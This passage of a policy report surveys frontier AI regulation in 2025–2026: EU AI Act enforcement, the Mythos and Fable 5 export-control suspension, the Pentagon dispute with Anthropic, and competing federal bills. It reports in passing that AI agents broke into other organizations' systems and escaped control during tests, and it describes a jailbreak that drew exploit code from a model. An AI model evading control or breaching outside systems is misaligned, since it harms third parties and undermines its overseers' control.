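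OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies under the most visible pressure, both signed the code. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to both companies after their agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests, because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. No developer is publicly known to have been fined under these rules.

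Signing therefore gives a company little protection once something has gone wrong, and refusing has brought no visible disadvantage so far, though it may later. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, named Meta and Google DeepMind among developers whose agents had escaped control. If the Commission opened a case against Meta, the company would have to defend its safety measures without being able to cite the code.

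The code may also be becoming a minimum standard for companies that never accepted it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, infers from the office's first requests for information that officials expected companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If he is right, a company that refuses to sign still cannot do much less than the signers.

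The investigations could fail because the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents of OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during tests. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, think the rules do not cover testing and leave Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* California officials found a similar gap in SB 53, but the Commission is reading the Act more broadly than they read their law.

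Even where the Act clearly applies, companies decide much of what it means in practice. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers choose for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these as choices. She proposes classifying such choices publicly, which would make them visible without dictating them. Hungary has gone further and suggested placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

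Limited staff and foreign pressure may explain the absence of fines better than the developers' statements about the code do. Soares reports that the AI Office has 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

Developers' warnings about their own technology may also be used against them. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said in October that such warnings might be marketing, but that a company should not put a system it calls very dangerous on the market.

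### The delay and what it left alone

On July 3, 2025, a week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They included Mensch of Mistral and the chief executives of Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML. They wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Technology trade groups and some member states also called for a delay.

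The Commission first ruled out a pause, but in November 2025 it proposed one for high-risk systems in a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The table compares the original dates with those the EU finally adopted, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
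| High-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The executives asked for a 24-month delay. They got 16 months for most high-risk systems, 12 months for those built into products, and no delay for general-purpose models. A frontier developer must still evaluate its most powerful models, reduce their risks, protect them from attack and report serious incidents.

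Company pressure probably contributed to the delay, but the EU also wasn't ready. The technical standards meant to explain how to comply with the high-risk rules were late. Member states had until August 2025 to set up contact points for their national regulators, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission they had done so (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Starting on time would have meant enforcing unclear rules with regulators that did not yet exist in some countries.

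In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI, Google and Mistral argued that the law should focus on uses of AI and leave the underlying models mostly alone. The outcome is nearly the reverse, because the EU is now enforcing its rules on models, while most of its rules on risky uses do not apply until the end of 2027. A bank that screens job applicants with a general-purpose model therefore has more time to comply than the model's developer.

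The rules on models may have survived because they were already in force when the Commission proposed the amendments. By then most leading developers had signed the code of practice, so they could hardly claim that compliance was impossible. Mistral had signed too, within weeks of Mensch's request for a pause. This fits the idea of a ratchet, but Virkkunen's department also had a simpler reason to keep the rules, since the AI Office, unlike many national regulators, was ready to enforce them.

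The Commission conceded more on liability. In 2025 it shelved a separate proposal that would have made it easier for victims to hold AI companies responsible for harm, and unlike the high-risk rules, this proposal has no new date. Benifei and three colleagues now describe its absence as one of the gaps in the law.

### Britain's voluntary route

Britain, which had left the EU before the Commission proposed the AI Act, chose to regulate uses of AI through existing agencies. After ChatGPT appeared, the government set up an AI Safety Institute to study the most advanced models and hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023. Leading developers agreed there to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement was not legally binding and the institute had no power to demand access.

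The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) note in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that it had not imposed them a year later. Ministers had put off the bill, reportedly in part to stay in step with the new Trump administration, and were also counting on AI for economic growth. Companies' cooperation with the institute may have forestalled a law by making it seem less urgent, but the government's other motives are enough to explain the delay.

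Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible regulator for advanced AI development that would enforce broad principles. Unlike the institute, this regulator could compel a reluctant company to cooperate. But the EU's experience suggests that legal authority does not guarantee quick access. According to The New Indian Express, it took the EU months to test Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, because of export control orders from the US government.

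## Claude Mythos and federal review before release

The export controls that delayed Europe's tests of Mythos came from a US administration that had promised to leave AI developers alone. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind a Biden-era rule on AI exports because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Thirteen months later the department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. By then Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over how the military could use its Claude models, and had announced that one of them was too good at hacking to release.

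### The dispute over usage limits

The US military began using Claude in 2024, and for a time Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Around September 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop those terms from the contract and permit "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused.

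On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). On March 3, Hegseth formally determined under a procurement law that buying from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk. That determination was narrower than his announcement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it applied only where customers used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. He also called the action legally unsound and said the company would sue.

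The case produced two rulings because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government. She described the record justifying their actions as "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse military tasks, and said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and contracts.

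Anthropic had committed to the usage limits voluntarily, and the Pentagon treated them as a defect in the product. The Pentagon's demand was unrelated to making frontier models safer, but because of it, Anthropic was already in court against the government when it announced Mythos.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to a group of partners, including Amazon Web Services, in a program called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious security vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to fix such flaws (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

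No law required this restriction, and no official is known to have asked for it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model it was not selling.

### A voluntary review, limited to hacking

Trump signed an executive order on AI security on June 2. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed signing a similar order because he worried it could weaken the country's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The White House had already invited AI executives to the postponed signing.

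The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with two steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark, whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may help officials choose those partners.

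Only the second step is voluntary. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that a developer can neither see nor contest the benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026). In the text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although many summaries say they come before public release. Under that wording, officials would have had a chance to examine Mythos Preview before the Glasswing partners received it.

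The order created no penalties and did not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. It rests on the president's general authority, so a later president can revoke it. Most of it concerns protecting government networks, fixing software flaws and prosecuting hackers, which helped an administration that opposed regulation present the review as cyber defense. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models at all and called that level of oversight "government overreach".

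Anthropic welcomed the order, but Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, dated June 10, called it an incremental step and asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. On June 12, the government used such a power against Anthropic.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners on June 9. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse, which the US and British governments had helped to test.

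On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs an export license. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls their use against AI models unprecedented. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg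 report republished by News Times (2026). Four House members, two from each party, asked him for the evidence. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

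These were Anthropic's own tests, and officials may have had other evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He also said that no other department had conducted a review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The administration said Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

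Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to the standard behind it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied the same standard to every developer. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

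Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 he let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, reserving the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He removed the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

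Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing. Some of this continued existing work. But the promise of early access covers every area relevant to national security, while the executive order covers only hacking.

### How far the review binds

At the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners, on June 26. Altman told employees in a memo quoted by Quartz (2026) that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said that Sol, the most capable version, had not reached the "critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on two web browsers, the model had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced a working one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public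 on July 9, after further government tests and what Altman called "many changes".

| | Executive order | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government steps in | Before release to trusted partners | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| How long it takes | Up to 30 days | 18 days offline | 13 days of limited release |
| Legal basis | The president's general authority | Export control law | None; a request |
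| Whether the developer can refuse | Yes | No | Formally, yes |

A White House official said of OpenAI's release that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But Tom's Hardware cites unnamed sources who said that Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. The official also cited the June order as barring mandatory licenses. However, the order says only that its section on frontier models does not authorize a licensing requirement, and another section preserves departments' existing powers. Lutnick could therefore demand an export license ten days after Trump signed the order.

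When a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process. Suppose a month's delay for review costs a developer $200 million and a recall would cost it $1 billion. Volunteering then costs less on average if skipping the review raises the chance of a recall by more than 20 percentage points. Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model in July.

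This power to block releases has a gap because export controls restrict access by foreigners. A developer that could verify its users' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, even if Americans could use the model to cause harm.

It is also hard for a company to know what officials expect. The White House went over a draft of the review process with several companies on August 4 but decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The process was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

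The government has little capacity to test AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tested both companies' models, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. By November it had a new name and no permanent director, and it had stopped publishing its research. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

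Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in November to make the NSA's review mandatory. The review would last 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. They could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill's written requirements would be stricter than the order's, but it would give developers a time limit that Anthropic did not have in June.

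### Why the government acted

Anthropic's warning probably influenced the executive order. Trump signed it eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, and it addresses the danger Anthropic had described. Anthropic says it began working with officials on the order's approach about two weeks after the announcement. The order's plan to give trusted partners early access so they can strengthen critical infrastructure also closely resembles Project Glasswing. The flaws were in other companies' software, and those companies could confirm them, so officials did not have to take Anthropic's word for the danger.

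The capability might have forced the government to act even if Anthropic had said nothing. By early June, OpenAI was also giving only vetted users unrestricted access to its models capable of hacking, and officials restricted GPT-5.6 although OpenAI rated it below the company's own critical level. Officials could have learned of the danger from CAISI, which already tested models before release, or from an attack. Anthropic's warning probably brought the review forward, perhaps by months, and gave officials an example to copy.

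Neither explanation fits the suspension of Fable 5 very well. Anthropic had said Fable was safe enough to release, and the ability in question was apparently common among older models. That makes it harder to dismiss the third explanation, that the government was settling a dispute with one company. Hegseth had refused the same month to reconsider Anthropic's exclusion, and Judge Lin later found that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance". Lutnick gave no reasons and did not consult other departments.

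But Lin ruled on the actions of Trump and the Pentagon, and the export controls came from the Commerce Department after a report by Amazon, one of Anthropic's own partners. Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon fought to keep its exclusion of Anthropic. Lutnick also took part in restricting OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the government. The government made a request to OpenAI before its release but issued an order to Anthropic after its release. That may be because OpenAI had been briefing officials on GPT-5.6 since before the order against Anthropic, or because Fable was already on the market.

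Most likely, officials who had become worried about hacking overreacted to a jailbreak report, and bad relations with Anthropic made them less willing to wait for its reply. The Commerce Department's answers to the House members' questions would be the best test of this explanation. Retaliation would be much more plausible if officials had found the same abilities in other companies' models and left those models alone.

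### What rivals learn about candor

OpenAI had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 even though it made no public warning comparable to Anthropic's. That counts against the conclusion a competitor could draw from this sequence, that a company which calls its model dangerous will have it taken away. Under the executive order, a developer also cannot avoid the NSA's benchmark by keeping quiet about its model's dangers. Anthropic's candor brought it some influence over the order and may have brought publicity too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

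Being open about what its model will refuse to do hurt Anthropic more. The appeals court relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Under the majority's reading, a company that wants military contracts has reason to promise fewer limits, much as SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vaguer safety frameworks.

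Rivals may also tell officials about risks privately and say less in public. OpenAI briefed the White House early and never had to withdraw GPT-5.6. Officials then get the information they need, but outside researchers and state legislators do not. The federal government did not publish its review process in 2026, and by the autumn it had not published its test results either.

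## Company proposals for a federal law and the override of state law

By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had safety laws for frontier developers, and the Commerce Department had used an unexplained letter to force Anthropic to take two models offline. Several developers wanted Congress to pass one national law instead. They discussed a bargain with legislators in which companies would accept national duties and Congress would override state laws on the same subject, known as federal preemption. A strong national law could protect more people than the three state laws do, but preemption would leave little protection in their place if the national law were weak.

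### Overriding state laws without replacing them

Republicans first tried to override state law without imposing any safety duties in return. Senator Ted Cruz led an effort in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, as Lennett recounts in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). Supporters put a version of the ban into a budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote overstates senators' opposition to the ban, because Cruz voted with the majority once he had lost.

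President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the order, the federal government can sue and withhold money, but a state law stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

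Pressure from Washington still coincided with weaker state laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Butler's group said the new version removed many important testing requirements. In Utah, a Republican legislator's bill on frontier safety plans passed a state House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it considered the bill "unfixable", and that the bill died there.

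The developers disagreed about preemption. Google, Meta and OpenAI asked for it in 2025, and xAI sued Colorado. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year ban in a New York Times essay in June 2025, calling it too blunt. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it still preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

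### The patchwork and the race with China

Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't afford to follow fifty different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure depends on the association's assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI.

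The argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. Most of those 131 laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The three frontier laws use nearly the same thresholds and impose mostly the same duties, partly because companies lobbied for new laws to copy existing ones. A bank that uses AI in several states may face a real patchwork of rules, but a frontier developer mainly faces differences in deadlines, fines and fees, plus an audit requirement in Illinois.

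The other main argument is that rules would let China take the lead in AI. The White House used a version of it in its legislative framework of March 2026, which asked Congress to stop state laws from working against a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". According to this argument, safety rules slow American developers down, Chinese developers will not slow down with them, and the country that leads in AI will have a decisive military and economic advantage.

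Gilad Abiri, a law professor, disputes all of this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that technical leads in AI are too short to justify giving up lasting safeguards. The performance gap between American and Chinese models, he notes, fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also thinks clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Deregulation, in his view, makes every country less secure because dangerous abilities spread to terrorists and other hostile groups. If each government drops its safeguards for fear of the other, both end up exposed to the same accidents and attacks.

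Abiri's figures on the gap can also support his opponents. If China is only a few months behind, a delay of a few months matters more than if it were several years behind. The effect also depends on whether a rule delays releases or slows development. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and a law holds back each release by one month for testing. If they keep building the next model during the test, their lead in released models falls to seven months and stays there. If the law instead slows development by 10%, they lose 1.2 months every year, and the lead is gone in less than seven years. Audits, published safety plans and tests before release mostly delay releases. Only pacing, which deliberately limits how fast capabilities grow, is meant to slow development.

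The China argument also doesn't support preemption by itself. A national law as strict as the state laws would slow developers about as much, except that it would spare them duplicated paperwork. The argument supports weak rules, whether the states or the federal government write them.

### Six federal texts

Between June and December 2026, companies and legislators produced six main texts. OpenAI published a policy blueprint on June 2. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Anthropic published a framework on June 10. In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved their frontier safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's own draft bill leaked in October, and Trahan announced a revised FRONTIER Act in November.

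In the table, a dash marks a subject on which published accounts of a text mention no provision.

| Text | Who can block a model | Who evaluates | Audits | Liability | Pacing | State laws overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Nobody | CAISI, plus private assessors it certifies | Yearly | No blanket exemption for developers | Progress measured, no limits | Those on the same frontier risks |
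| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June | – | Licensed private organizations | Every six months | Shield for the evaluators | None | Those on how companies develop models, for three years |
| Anthropic's framework, June | The government | A government agency or authorized private organizations | Required, no interval given | – | None | None unless the federal law is strong |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Commerce Department, at once | Licensed private organizations, for the very largest developers | Yearly | Shield for the evaluators | None | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
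| Anthropic's leaked bill, October | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | Periodic evaluations | State common law stays | None | Same three subjects, plus state orders to suspend a model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | The government | Independent verification organizations | – | – | None | Only those weaker than the federal law |

### OpenAI's blueprint

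OpenAI called its plan "reverse federalism". It argued that states had tested ideas first and that Congress should now write the common parts of their laws into a national law that overrides them. The company would add annual outside audits and a mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, before the public release of the most capable models. It opposed blanket protection from liability, two months after backing a broad liability shield in Illinois.

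The mandatory evaluation could not block a release. CAISI would recommend fixes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if CAISI had the staff to test four models at a time and six arrived in the same month, two could reach the public without any federal evaluation. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line analysis for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) observes that the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI had the least capacity. She suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead of granting automatic permission.

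Khan's main objection is that state laws would be gone before the federal replacement worked. Congress can override state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop tests and certify assessors. There is still no agreed way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. She also questions why OpenAI wants a new industry of private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for the government to test directly.

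OpenAI's blueprint asks for preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean after the institutions exist. But preemption would wait for the institutions only if a bill explicitly required it, and the FRONTIER Act did not.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though states could still regulate the models' use. It met resistance from both parties. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, but the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption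 a "non-starter". A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the preemption clause to challenge state laws in court.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23 with two more members from each party. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and enforce general laws that don't single out developers. But the bill dropped the three-year limit, so the override would last until Congress repealed it.

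In return, the bill would impose duties that go beyond the state laws. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its safety framework. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed organization to judge whether the framework is good enough. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for frameworks, which no state has done. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 did not cover.

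A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is less strict than it may sound, because a developer that predicts enormous benefits could justify more danger than one that predicts modest benefits. The developer also usually knows the most about the model's benefits and risks.

The bill would also give the secretary of commerce a power to stop models without going to court first:

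1. The secretary issues a provisional order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The order takes effect at once. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has to decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order expires after at most 45 days unless the secretary replaces it with a final order that explains the facts and reasons.
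4. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. A court can set it aside only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

These steps answer some of the complaints about the suspension of Fable 5. The secretary would have to give reasons and hold a hearing on request, and no other official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the suspension on laws about foreign military intelligence. A future secretary might still use export controls by citing those laws instead of catastrophic risk.

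The July text also has the gap that Khan feared. It sets no later start date for preemption, so states would lose their powers as soon as the bill was signed, while developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The stricter assessments of the very largest developers would begin up to a year after the first evaluator got a license. If Trump signed the bill on January 1, 2027, the main federal duties would begin by January 2028, and the assessments might start later that year. Existing state laws could survive if a court read the word "new" to mean laws passed after the federal one. Trahan's office instead said the bill would federalize the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

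OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, including outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal audit mandate, although the blueprint had proposed one in June. OpenAI was also the strongest supporter of separate talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried those talks would let the industry police itself.

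### What Anthropic asked for in June and in October

Anthropic's June framework went further than OpenAI's on the government's power to stop a release. Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. Qualified outsiders would test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei also asked for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

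On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to congressional offices. A spokesperson said it represented the June framework. The draft kept much of that framework, including safety plans, reports on new models, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, but it made the power to block a model much harder to use.

Commerce could seek a suspension only if a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describe the procedure:

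1. The developer hires and pays an evaluator that has registered with Commerce. The evaluator certifies its own qualifications.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds, it has to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
3. Commerce makes its own detailed case to a federal court in Washington, D.C.
4. A judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and has to consider the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public.

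The draft would let a judge stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or using it internally. But Commerce could not act on its own, and Politico reported that the draft barred every other federal agency from suspending a model.

The thresholds would limit only the government's power to block a model. The developer of a model that might kill only a few people would still have to test it and publish a report, and victims could still sue. Mother Jones therefore went too far in objecting that the government would be unable to regulate such a model. Anthropic took the thresholds from California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers.

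The thresholds leave a gap, though. The FRONTIER Act counts only harm from a single incident. If a model would help 30 criminals, working separately, to kill ten people each, the secretary could not issue an emergency order despite the 300 deaths, because no single attack would kill more than 50. Anthropic's draft would narrow the power further by limiting it to three listed causes, which do not include automated AI research, the fourth danger in the June framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that leading laboratories had recently disclosed had caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. A judge could still find an imminent risk before any harm occurred, but Commerce would have no past disaster on that scale to cite as evidence.

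### The gap in the preemption clause

Anthropic had argued in June that states should keep "full authority to legislate" unless Congress passed a strong federal law, according to CNA. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The two positions are consistent only if the bill would be a strong federal law.

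It would arguably have been stronger than the state laws on audits, since evaluators would have assessed the models themselves as well as the company's compliance with its own plan. It would also have required developers to report when a model broke containment and got into outside systems. But it gave Commerce no authority to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model. Tightening the rules would have required another act of Congress, because states would have lost the power to do so and no federal agency would have gained it. Nat Purser of AVERI told Hashim that a law that overrides state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

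Hashim reports that the clause in Anthropic's draft also went further than the FRONTIER Act's, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. By October, eight states were suing OpenAI and asking courts to order the company to stop testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic's draft might have blocked such orders, even though it left states' ordinary liability law in place. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, thought the draft would probably make it harder to stop a model than under existing law.

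### The critics and the company's answer

The dispute was partly about the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, the legal research group, expected that auditors who need no license would compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Still, he called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had gone, but he judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim agreed that it was weaker overall and listed improvements, such as better security rules and ways to handle automated AI research.

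Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the criticism within days. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced much of the answer in his newsletter, thezvi. Cimino made four main points:

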